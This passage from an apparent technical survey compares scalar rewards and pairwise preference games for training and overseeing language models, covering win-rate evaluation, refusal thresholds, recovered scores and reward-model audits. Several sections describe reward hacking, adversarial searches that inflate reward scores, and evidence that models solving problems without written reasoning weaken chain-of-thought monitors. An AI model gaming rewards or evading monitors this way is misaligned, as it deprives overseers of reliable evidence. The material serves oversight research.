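The standard fix is to choose a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy, and measure every later version's win rate against it on the same prompts. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that this win rate is well defined without the Bradley–Terry model. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that a win rate against some fixed distribution of answers is the only evaluation that preference data alone can support. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average reward equals a log-odds win rate plus a constant, so the usual training chart also implicitly compares the model with an opponent.

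The judge also has to stay fixed. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model on moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments per prompt and then judged all 28 pairs in both orders. Because the judge and policy were the same network, training changed both. On a separate set of arguments rated by people, the share of pairs that the judge left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. Some signs suggested improvement, such as the trained model changing its verdict on ambiguous moral questions in only 6.6% of cases when the options were reversed, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and detecting this required a benchmark with reference answers.

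A frozen opponent also becomes less informative as the policy improves. Once a policy wins 98% of the time, its win rate can rise by only two more points. *Writing-RL* (2025) reports this problem in training, where weak reference answers quickly saturated a pairwise reward. A high win rate against a single opponent can also mislead. The model that Munos and colleagues trained against one fixed opponent would have looked nearly perfect on a chart of wins against that opponent, although it lost heavily to the RLHF baseline.

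A pool of opponents helps with both problems. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, plays each saved version of a policy against a fixed set of frozen ones and summarises the results in a chess-style rating. It uses the rating only to review training afterwards, never as a reward. Each pairing lasts 200 rallies, so the measured win rate between evenly matched players is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Reducing this to one point would take about 9,600 rallies. A language model developer would need a similar number of judged comparisons to detect small changes in win rate against one opponent.

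In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained writing models with a pairwise judge but fitted a separate scalar reward model to track progress. The judge compared each response with another from the same policy. The team had considered using a good answer from an earlier round as the reference but found that it soon became too weak. The scalar model played no part in training the policy.

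This monitor detected a failure in a comparison run that used an ordinary scalar reward. The model in that run had begun to write gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, the highest of all the models tested. The monitor gave it 2.83 and gave the model trained with the pairwise judge 3.84. This is good evidence that a per-response score is useful to an overseer, and it shows that the score doesn't have to be the training target. However, the monitor had an advantage because Jia and colleagues fitted it to human preferences on the same test prompts.

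### Choosing among N samples

Scores remain useful after training. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N responses to a prompt, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. This improves the output without changing the policy, and it works on models that developers can access only through a paid interface.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, propose a pairwise version called Best-of-Nash. It draws N responses, asks the preference model about every pair, and solves a small preference game in which both players must choose from these N responses. The solution is a set of probabilities p₁, …, p_N, found by a linear program:

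maximise v, subject to Σⱼ pⱼ · P(yⱼ ≻ yᵢ) ≥ v for every candidate yᵢ

Here v is the win rate that the mixture guarantees against every candidate. The system draws its answer from the mixture.

With N = 16, best-of-N needs 16 scores and Best-of-Nash needs 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. With N = 64, the counts are 64 and 2,016. Each comparison also requires the judge to read two responses. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, note that pairwise ranking is especially compute-intensive when the judge reasons before each verdict. As a compromise, they offer a model that reads a whole group of responses and scores and ranks them together.

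Picking a winner takes fewer than 120 comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a knockout, which compares the best response so far with the next one and keeps the winner. This takes 15 comparisons for 16 responses. If one response beats all the others, it will win the knockout, and Best-of-Nash would also return it with certainty. Confirming that it beats every rival takes at most 14 more comparisons, for a total of at most 29.

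Such clear winners seem to be common. Hosseini and colleagues found that the response with the highest average win rate beat every other candidate in 73.8% of samples of 64. Without a clear winner, the knockout result can depend on the order in which the responses enter, so the full set of comparisons may be worth running.

The extra comparisons may also improve the chosen answers somewhat. Hosseini and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise model from the same base model on the same data, then had each choose among 128 candidates. Another language model compared the chosen answers with ones that people had preferred. The reward model's choices won 64.0% of the time, and randomly chosen candidates won 47.0%. The pairwise model's choices, made with Best-of-Nash, won 68.0% but required 8,128 comparisons per prompt. The paper's main experiments use only 100 prompts per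 dataset, and at that size a four-point gap could easily be chance.

### When every candidate is unacceptable

Purely relative choice also can't detect when every candidate is unacceptable, and more computation doesn't fix this. Suppose a user asks how to poison someone and all 16 samples comply. The preference model can still rank them, because some are clearer than others, and Best-of-Nash returns one. The guaranteed win rate v doesn't help detect this, because it equals one half for every set of candidates.

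A cleverer rule would not help. Suppose three good answers have true qualities of 5, 4 and 3, and three terrible ones have −5, −6 and −7. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences in quality, so both sets produce the same table of comparisons. Any rule that uses only this table must treat the two sets alike, so it can't accept the good answers and reject the terrible ones.

Best-of-N has the same weakness if it always returns the highest-scoring candidate. But a system with scores can set a minimum, and refuse or call a person when all 16 candidates fall below it. This is probably the most important of the six uses for safety, because it lets the system give no answer.

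### Why a threshold needs an anchor

The reply is that a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't supply a sound threshold either, because the zero point on its scale is arbitrary. The training data can't determine the constant c(x) that the model adds to every score for a prompt x. If c(x) is +3 for one prompt and −3 for another, a threshold of zero might accept every answer to the first prompt and reject equally good answers to the second.

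Measurements suggest that this is a real problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of a dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On a related dataset, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models. Part of that shift may reflect real differences in quality, since the two datasets contain responses from different sources. But differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores on the second dataset, while human ratings showed no such differences, so a threshold there would select responses partly by their prompt rather than their quality.

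Developers can set the zero point by collecting different data. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) give labellers the option to reject all the responses they see, and set that option's reward to zero. A response's reward is then the log-odds of a labeller choosing it over rejection, so a positive reward means "acceptable".

Even an anchored threshold must rise with the number of samples. If 90% of single responses to a hard prompt score below a threshold of zero, the chance that all 32 samples do is only about 3%, so at least one will nearly always pass, sometimes only because of a scoring error. For all 32 to fail 90% of the time, the threshold must be higher than 99.7% of single scores.

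Rho and Lee tested this on 1,000 movie-review prompts, with a 270-million-parameter model and simulated labellers. With a threshold of zero, the number of unacceptable responses that passed rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. A calibrated threshold, checked after 16 samples and again after 32, cut the number to 63, and average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. The task was to generate text with positive sentiment, so the results may not carry over to dangerous requests.

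A simpler anchor works with models that developers already have. Choose a known safe answer y₀ to the prompt, such as a refusal, and require every candidate to beat it by a margin m:

- With a reward model, accept y if r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) > m.
- With a pairwise model, accept y if P(y ≻ y₀ | x) > σ(m).

A reward model can test a candidate by subtracting the refusal's score from the candidate's, which cancels the unknown c(x). A pairwise model can compare the candidate with the refusal directly. The two rules agree exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. For 16 candidates, the reward model computes 17 scores, including the refusal's, and the pairwise model makes 16 comparisons, so scoring loses nearly all of its computational advantage. If no candidate passes, the system returns the refusal. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) already uses an anchor in training, where a pairwise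 judge compares each response with a known correct answer.

With cyclic preferences, it matters whether a system chooses a candidate before or after the safety check. Suppose B beats A, A beats the refusal, and the refusal beats B. A system that chooses first picks its favourite candidate, B, which fails the check, so the system refuses. A system that runs the check first removes B and returns A.

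The type of anchor matters too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried subtracting the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt before selecting responses across prompts. This lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtraction moved selections away from the prompts with the best candidates, so the raw scores contained useful information about differences between prompts. A refusal may be a safer anchor because it doesn't get better when the candidates do, but the experiment didn't test refusals.

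An anchor works only if the learned model compares it correctly with the candidates. Labellers who reward helpfulness may prefer a detailed harmful answer to a refusal, and a model trained on their choices would rank that answer above a refusal anchor, so the answer would pass the check. On harmless prompts, almost any useful answer beats a refusal, so the check removes few mediocre answers. These weaknesses affect both reward models and pairwise models.

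## The case that little is lost, because a score can be recovered

In response to the objection about lost tools, supporters of a third view argue that overseers can still score a single response after a model is trained with a preference game. At equilibrium, the trained policy and its reference policy together determine a score for every response, and anyone with access to both can compute it. Supporters add that most oversight comes from monitors that check what a model writes and does, regardless of the signal used to train it.

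### From the equilibrium to a score

Take the game with a KL penalty and fix one player's policy at the Nash policy, π*. That player's own penalty is then a constant, so the other player chooses π to maximise

P(π ≻ π*) − τ · KL(π, μ)

This is the objective of ordinary reward training, except that each response's win rate against π* replaces its reward, and τ replaces β. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, note that the closed form for the optimum holds for any reward function, so it also holds for this one. The best reply to the Nash policy is therefore

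π(y | x) = μ(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π* | x) / τ) / Z(x)

The Nash policy is the best reply to itself, as *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) notes. Putting π* on the left-hand side, taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

τ · log(π*(y | x) / μ(y | x)) = P(y ≻ π* | x) − τ · log Z(x)

The left-hand side is DPO's implicit reward, with τ in place of β. The right-hand side is the response's win rate against the Nash policy, minus a constant for each prompt. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) states an equivalent equation and describes it as the target of every algorithm for Nash learning from human feedback.

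The constant τ · log Z(x) can also be calculated. Averaged over the Nash policy's own responses to a prompt, the win rate is one half and the log-ratio is the KL divergence from the reference policy, so the constant equals 1/2 − τ · KL(π*, μ). An overseer can estimate it by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging their log-ratios, without asking a judge to compare responses. This method does not work for ordinary reward training, because the average reward depends on an arbitrary zero point.

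### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A beats B in 70% of comparisons and C in 90%, and B beats C in 80%. The reference policy gives them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and τ is 0.2. Solving the equation numerically gives this equilibrium:

| | reference policy | Nash policy | score, τ · log(π*/μ) | win rate against the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
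| A | 20% | 53.1% | 0.195 | 62.5% |
| B | 30% | 31.6% | 0.010 | 44.0% |
| C | 50% | 15.3% | −0.236 | 19.3% |

Adding the constant, 0.429, to each score gives the win rate, apart from rounding. An overseer who knew τ and the two policies' probabilities could therefore fill in the last column.

The sign of the score is easy to misread. A response gains probability whenever its win rate against the Nash policy exceeds the constant, which is below one half here. Training therefore made B slightly more likely, although B loses 56% of its comparisons with that policy.

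The gap between two scores also carries less information than a gap between Bradley–Terry rewards, which gives the chance that one response beats the other. A's score is 0.185 higher than B's because A's win rate against a common opponent is 18.5 percentage points higher. The two scores aren't enough to work out that A wins 70% of its direct comparisons with B.

### What the recovered score leaves out

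The recovered score measures a response against one opponent. In the example, B wins 61% of comparisons with the reference policy but only 44% with the Nash policy, though people's preferences have not changed. Scores from two training runs therefore mean different things if the runs end at different policies.

The score makes transcripts easier to sort. Once an overseer has estimated the constant for each prompt, they can compare responses to different prompts on one scale, where 50% means "as good as this policy's usual answer". Very low values mark answers well below the policy's usual standard. But because the score is relative, it can't show when all of a policy's answers to a prompt are unacceptable.

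During training the opponent keeps changing, and the score changes with it. In the table version of Nash-MD, the update that Munos and colleagues give can be rewritten in terms of the score τ · log(π/μ):

new score = (1 − ητ) · old score + ητ · win rate against this round's opponent + constant

The score partway through training is thus a running average of win rates against past opponents. With the step sizes for which Munos and colleagues prove convergence, the weights on these opponents after T rounds, from oldest to newest, are proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to T. After 100 rounds, about half the weight falls on the last 30 opponents. An overseer who reads the score at this point sees an average of comparisons with policies that training has since replaced.

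Neural networks add further error because they only approximate the equilibrium. The log-ratio of a long response is a sum over its tokens, so small deviations add up. If training has shifted the log-probability of each token by an average of 0.02 for reasons unrelated to preference, the log-ratio of a 500-token response is off by 10. At τ = 0.1, this changes the score by 1, the whole range of possible win rates.

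Developers can test for such errors because they still have the preference model. They can take two responses to a prompt, estimate each one's win rate against samples from the policy, and check whether the difference matches the difference in scores. A simpler check is that the scores of two responses to the same prompt can't differ by more than 1 at equilibrium, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. This bound also limits how far a preference game can suppress a harmful answer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out that DPO's implicit reward has no such bound. Passing these checks would not show that the scores match human judgement, which has to be tested separately.

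Later training stages make the preference score harder to recover in practice. If developers follow preference tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, the released model's probabilities reflect both stages. To recover the score, an overseer needs copies of the model from just before and just after preference tuning, and outsiders rarely have both.

Even an exact score can't represent a cycle in preferences. In the three-group example, 65% of people prefer y₂ to y₁, 67.5% prefer y₃ to y₂ and 67.5% prefer y₁ to y₃. With an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ 35.6%, 32.7% and 31.7% of the time, and their win rates against that mixture are 50.6%, 49.8% and 49.5%. The recovered scores rank y₁ first, y₂ second and y₃ third, which is wrong for two of the three pairs, and they make large majorities look like near-ties. As τ approaches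 zero, all three win rates approach one half, so in the limit the scores contain no information about how the answers differ. To see the cycle, the overseer has to use the preference model to compare the answers in pairs.

Averaging can also hide how much outcomes vary. Horwitz and colleagues point out that an answer some people love and others hate can have the same average win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. So can an answer that always beats half of the opponent's responses and always loses to the rest. Their alternative game uses a risk-adjusted win rate instead, which changes how much bad outcomes count. The equilibrium equation keeps its form, so an overseer could recover a risk-adjusted score in the same way. Ordinary reward models also average over disagreement, so this weakness is no reason to prefer them.

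### Methods that turn comparisons into scores

Many supposedly reward-free methods already compute a number for each response. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is the clearest case. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its objective as the average win rate against a fixed policy, minus a KL penalty. The policy that maximises this objective has the same exponential form as the equilibrium above, with the fixed policy as the opponent. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore writes IPO as ordinary RLHF in which the reward is the win rate against the reference policy.

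Developers don't have to compute that win rate, because it emerges from the loss:

loss = (log(π(winner | x) / μ(winner | x)) − log(π(loser | x) / μ(loser | x)) − 1/(2τ))²

For each labelled pair, the loss pulls the gap between the two responses' log-ratios towards 1/(2τ), which is 5 when τ = 0.1. If 70% of labellers prefer y to y′, the target is +5 for 70% of the labels and −5 for the rest, which averages to 2. A response has only one log-ratio, so it can't meet the targets for all its pairs. When both responses in each pair come from the fixed opponent, the loss is smallest when each response's log-ratio equals its average win rate divided by τ, plus a constant.

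IPO is closely related to a preference game. Wei and colleagues report an earlier result that minimising IPO's loss on comparisons of the policy's own fresh responses amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play. Both methods give an overseer a win rate to use as a recovered score, but IPO's is easier to interpret because its opponent stays fixed, while the opponent in self-play changes with the policy.

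*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes an algorithm with an even more visible reward. As *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* explains, each round defines a response's reward as its expected win rate against the current policy, then fits DPO's implicit reward to that value. In the practical version, an annotator scores several responses from the current policy and one from a stronger teacher model. These individual scores replace the win-rate ranking, even though the method was designed for general preferences.

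Reinforcement learning with a pairwise judge must also turn comparisons into scores. Comparing every pair of responses takes the most comparisons, and *IRPM* describes two methods that need fewer. A knockout tournament needs roughly n log n comparisons for n responses. *Writing-Zero* compares every response with one sampled from the group, so the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to n, though *IRPM* notes that nobody has explicitly measured how much this approximation may reduce performance.

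Developers can save the resulting scores during training, so an overseer can read them without having to reconstruct them. But the scores depend on how the judge's comparisons are converted into numbers. If each response is compared with a single reference and the judge only names a winner, a response's score can change from a loss to a win because the algorithm drew a weaker reference. Comparing all pairs averages out much of this chance variation.

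*IRPM* proposes a more direct conversion. Using only data on which of two responses people preferred, it trains a judge to critique and score a single response. For each labelled pair, the judge scores both responses several times. In one version, training rewards each score for the preferred response according to the share of the other response's scores that it exceeds. The resulting judges beat earlier judges of single responses by an average of 2.8% on three benchmarks and came close to leading pairwise judges. When used to train other models, they gave better results than pairwise judges with much less computation.

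This suggests that removing the score has limited practical benefit when the final algorithm needs one anyway. But *IRPM* builds on the Bradley–Terry model, so its judges handle cycles no better than other reward models do. If cycles are common in human preferences, converting comparisons to scores would discard the information that preference games are meant to keep.

### Monitors that don't depend on the reward

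The other half of the argument is that developers now monitor models directly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal use. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, usually small classifiers that read a model's internal state. Above it are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. None of these methods inherently needs a reward model. A reviewer can check a transcript for signs of deception or sabotage whether the model was trained with RLHF, DPO or a preference game.

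Monitors can also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends investing in this kind of monitoring because the text can reveal an intent to misbehave. A reward score can show that training favoured a response, but not why the model produced it.

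The same paper warns that reasoning is an imperfect and possibly fragile source of evidence, and newer findings support the warning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

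One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. A monitor that depends on written reasoning has less to examine when a model can solve such problems without it.

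Critics of preference games can therefore reply that overseers should hesitate to give up any other source of evidence. A reward score helps only if it catches harmful transcripts that the monitors miss. For example, if monitors miss 20% of harmful transcripts and the score catches 30% of those, the share missed falls to 14%.

A score recovered from the policy's probabilities has the advantage of not depending on the model to describe its reasoning honestly. But it reflects the judgements that trained the policy. If the judge saw only a polished final answer and missed the harm behind it, the answer would have won its comparisons and would score highly. An ordinary reward model trained on the same judgements would probably make the same mistake. Either kind of score is more useful for finding behaviour that training visibly rewarded than behaviour the model concealed.

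Developers who want a conventional score alongside a preference game can train a scalar reward model on the same comparisons and use it only for monitoring, as Jia and colleagues did with a pairwise judge. This requires an additional model, but it doesn't depend on the policy having reached equilibrium. Because the policy never trains against the monitoring model, training doesn't directly push the policy towards that model's errors. The protection is incomplete, since two models trained on the same comparisons may well share some errors.

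## What inspecting a reward reveals

The case for keeping a scalar reward depends partly on what an overseer can learn by inspecting it that they couldn't learn by inspecting the trained policy. Since 2025, researchers have examined the scores and internal workings of several open reward models and tried to reconstruct rewards from the behaviour of trained policies.

### Scoring every one-word answer

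An auditor can score every possible response to a prompt if the responses are short enough. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, most of them near the top of the public leaderboard RewardBench. All ten were built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 language models. The paper used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 tokens for a Gemma model and 128,000 for a Llama model. This produces a complete ranking, so an auditor doesn't have to guess which answers will be revealing.

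The rankings differed even between models from the same developer. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", while a Llama-based one put "freedom" first. The Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens were slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model's were mostly fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people. The Llama model scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, lower than every token except one piece of code. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected responses, and that training to avoid harm therefore teaches the reward model to penalise the words themselves.

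The study compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking based on 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts, made by 12,515 users of a website. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two models therefore ordered a random pair of items the same way about 78% of the time, and a model agreed with the human ranking about 65% of the time. "Black people" came roughly 200th in the human ranking and 6,600th on average in the models' rankings, out of more than 7,000 items.

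The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, so part of the gap between models and humans may come from the test. The disagreement between models is harder to dismiss, because all ten scored the same items. An overseer who inspects one reward model evidently learns little about another, even if both do well on the same benchmark.

The scores also separated bad answers from each other less finely than good ones, although distinguishing among bad answers matters most for safety. Agreement with humans fell from 0.19 among the 100 items people ranked highest to 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking labellers only which response is better, never which is worse, may contribute to this.

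The prompt's wording also affected the scores. Asking for the worst thing ever instead of the best did not simply reverse the ranking, and non-committal answers such as "depends" scored well on both prompts. When asked for the best thing ever, all ten models gave higher scores to more common words, but this effect remained statistically significant in only two after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was.

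Christian and colleagues also looked for the same information in fine-tuned language models by examining their most probable next tokens. These were mostly common openings such as "The" and "A", which reveal nothing about values. This is direct but limited evidence that inspecting a reward can reveal something that a quick look at a policy does not. They note that other prompts might have worked better, and they don't know how far a bias in the reward carries over to a policy trained under a KL penalty.

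An explicit reward also lets auditors look for exploits before any policy trains on it. Christian and colleagues adapted an algorithm from jailbreak research that swaps tokens to raise or lower a score. The best single token in the small Gemma model scored 4.56 on the original prompt, while the search found the string `**LIFE.`, which scored 9.45. Auditors could run a similar search on a pairwise preference model by looking for responses that beat a fixed comparison response by implausible margins.

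### Biases inherited from pretraining

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored the same ten models on 54 prompts, using word lists that psychologists sorted into agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). On positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

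Existing reward models differ in both their base model and their training data, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In runs on a second dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

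Inspecting the reward revealed this bias. The preference data were identical for both models, so reading them would not have revealed it. Inspecting the language models also revealed it, because the same split appeared in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models before anyone had trained a reward model on them.

To compare two language models directly, the study used the log-ratio of their probabilities, the same quantity as DPO's implicit reward. The raw log-ratio is misleading for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. A token that rises from 10% to 50% has a log-ratio of only 1.6. The researchers therefore weighted each log-ratio by the token's average probability in the two models, p and q:

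score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The common token now scores 0.48 and the rare one almost zero. To check the method, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words related to authority, and the weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. They then compared Gemma with Llama, treating Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the fine-tuned result. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of differently sized models from the two families.

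An overseer could apply this method without a reward model, by using it on a policy before and after a preference game. However, it works best for very short answers. For the clearest bias these audits have found, the policies contained much the same evidence as the reward.

### Tracing a score through the network

An auditor with access to a reward model's weights can also ask which parts of the network produced a score. Nadaf's software library does this using the last step of the calculation, which is linear:

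r = w · h + b

The reward is w·h + b, where h is the network's final internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, w is a fixed list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. A transformer builds h as a running total. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward component, which processes each token separately, and both add their output to the total. Multiplying each component's output by w splits the reward exactly into one contribution per component.

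Nadaf tested the library on two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs for each. The last feed-forward component seemed to matter most. It was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

A component can contribute a lot to the score without the score depending on it, because other parts of the network may compensate if it changes. To test for dependence, Nadaf replaced a component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and measured the change in reward. The contributions did not predict these effects. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one Skywork example, the last feed-forward component contributed 5.6 points but replacing it had almost no effect,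 while replacing the first one changed the reward by 30 points.

The comparison used only three pairs per model, one from each category, so the correlations are rough. They are still a good reason not to treat a list of contributions as an explanation. The replacement test is more reliable, but it takes about 30 minutes per pair on one data-centre GPU, compared with ten seconds to compute the contributions.

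Nadaf also looked for directions inside the network that correspond to concepts. In Skywork, pushing the internal state towards either "confidence" or "hedging" raised the reward. These are near-opposites, so the extracted directions probably share some other property that the model rewards.

Much of this would carry over to a pairwise preference model, which also ends in a single number. Its natural score is the log-odds that the first response wins:

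s(y, y′) = log( P(y ≻ y′) / (1 − P(y ≻ y′)) ) = w · h(x, y, y′) + b

If the judge is a language model that answers "A" or "B", w is the difference between the output weights for the two letters. The log-odds then split into contributions just as a reward does. However, the network reads both responses together, so each contribution belongs to the pair and can change with the opponent. It can also change with the order of the responses, which an auditor can separate out by running the model both ways:

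- content = ½ (s(y, y′) − s(y′, y))
- order = ½ (s(y, y′) + s(y′, y))

Suppose y wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds that the first response wins are 1.39 when y comes first and −0.41 when y′ does. The content part is 0.90, which corresponds to a 71% win rate for y, and the order part is 0.49. Both parts are sums over the network's components, so the auditor could see which layers contribute most to the order effect.

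The replacement test needs more adjustment. A reward model processes the preferred and rejected responses separately, so the auditor can swap activity between the two runs. A pairwise model reads both responses together, so the auditor needs a different second run. It could contain the same two responses in the opposite order, or a fixed reference answer in place of one of them. Nadaf validated the library only on models that read one response at a time.

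### When the reward rises and the model gets worse

All these methods start from the scalar reward, which can be high for bad reasons. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms: how correct the answer was, how well it matched the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and invalid commands.

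By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to collect points for good search behaviour without getting the answer right. Training collapsed around step 1,300, when responses became too long and were cut off. Verma doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed in the same way about 100 steps later.

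What worked was changing the formula so that the other terms counted only when the answer was at least partly right. With F as the correctness score between 0 and 1, the new reward was

reward = F + F · σ(F) · (other terms)

A completely wrong answer now gets no reward, however well it matches the retrieved text. Verma also recommends logging each term separately, so developers can see which one is increasing when the total rises but test accuracy falls.

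Because this reward was programmed, its failure was easier to diagnose than a learned reward's. Most learned reward models output only a total, with no labelled terms to log. ArmoRM is a partial exception because it predicts 19 separate objectives before combining them. Like a learned total, a win rate against a frozen opponent rises when a policy has learned to fool the judge. In both cases, an overseer needs a separate test that the training signal doesn't influence.

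Verma warns that an overseer who waits for the reward to look wrong may react late, because the training curves in these runs lagged behind changes in the model's actual ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

If no explicit reward exists, or a developer won't share it, auditors can try to infer one from what the model does. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, need only samples from the model before and after training. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and four from the original, then train a separate network R to pick out the trained model's response:

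P(response i is from the trained model) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ))

A network that solves this task perfectly outputs the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. The network therefore learns the implicit reward, up to scale, without access to any probabilities. It is also a separate model that auditors can inspect.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on policies they had trained with five known reward models. The reconstructed rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way as the original reward models 84% to 88% of the time. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards were almost as good as the original policies, winning 46% to 49% of comparisons against them.

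Next, they used a second network to split the reconstructed reward into features, with only a small number active for each response. They flagged features that were unusually strong on known examples of reward hacking. In a policy that had learned to write long answers, these included restating earlier points and adding unnecessary caveats. The reconstruction was more useful than the raw score for detecting hacking. Its flagged features scored a hacked response higher than a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the reward that had trained the policy and 50% for chance.

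The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, which limits its use against kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated. The experiments also used only target policies that came from ordinary reward training, so they don't show how well the method would work on a Nash policy. The equilibrium equation implies that the method should recover a multiple of each response's win rate against that policy.

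Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same policy. Doubling both the reward and the KL penalty, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. The ambiguity is more serious when features occur together. Suppose training made every response longer and more polite. A reward for length, a reward for politeness and any mixture of the two would all explain the change. To tell them apart, the auditor needs examples of responses that are long and rude or short and polite, and may have none.

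Finding a reward that fits also doesn't show that training used one. Christian and colleagues (2026) note that, under mild conditions, any language model can count as the reward-trained version of another. This includes a policy that came from a preference game.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, address the ambiguity by inferring a range of plausible rewards instead of one. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features from a language model and start with a broad probability distribution over the weights. They update this distribution with five batches of comparisons between responses from the model before and after training. In their main experiment, the models had been trained to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward.

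The distribution narrowed with each batch. When Bou and colleagues trained a new policy on the average reward after the first batch, the policy hacked that reward by drifting off topic, repeating itself and stopping abruptly. Training on rewards from later batches cut toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. An inferred reward can therefore describe past behaviour reasonably well and still be unsafe to optimise.

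Results were weaker on helpfulness, where the inferred reward identified the trained model's response in about 73% of pairs. A narrow distribution also doesn't prove that the inferred reward is accurate, because the method considers only weighted sums of its chosen features. If the true reward has another form, more data will make the auditor confident in a wrong answer.

The choice of comparisons matters as well as their number. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou et al., 2025) gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. Easy pairs fit nearly every candidate reward, so they rule out few of them. In the example above, a long, rude response paired with a short, polite one would be much more informative than another pair in which one response is both longer and more polite.

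Patel and colleagues prove that adding constraints from such difficult pairs always shrinks the set of possible rewards, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the correct reward stays in the set. Their method requires a clear gap between the two responses even when the scores are close. If people really are evenly split, the correct reward has no such gap.

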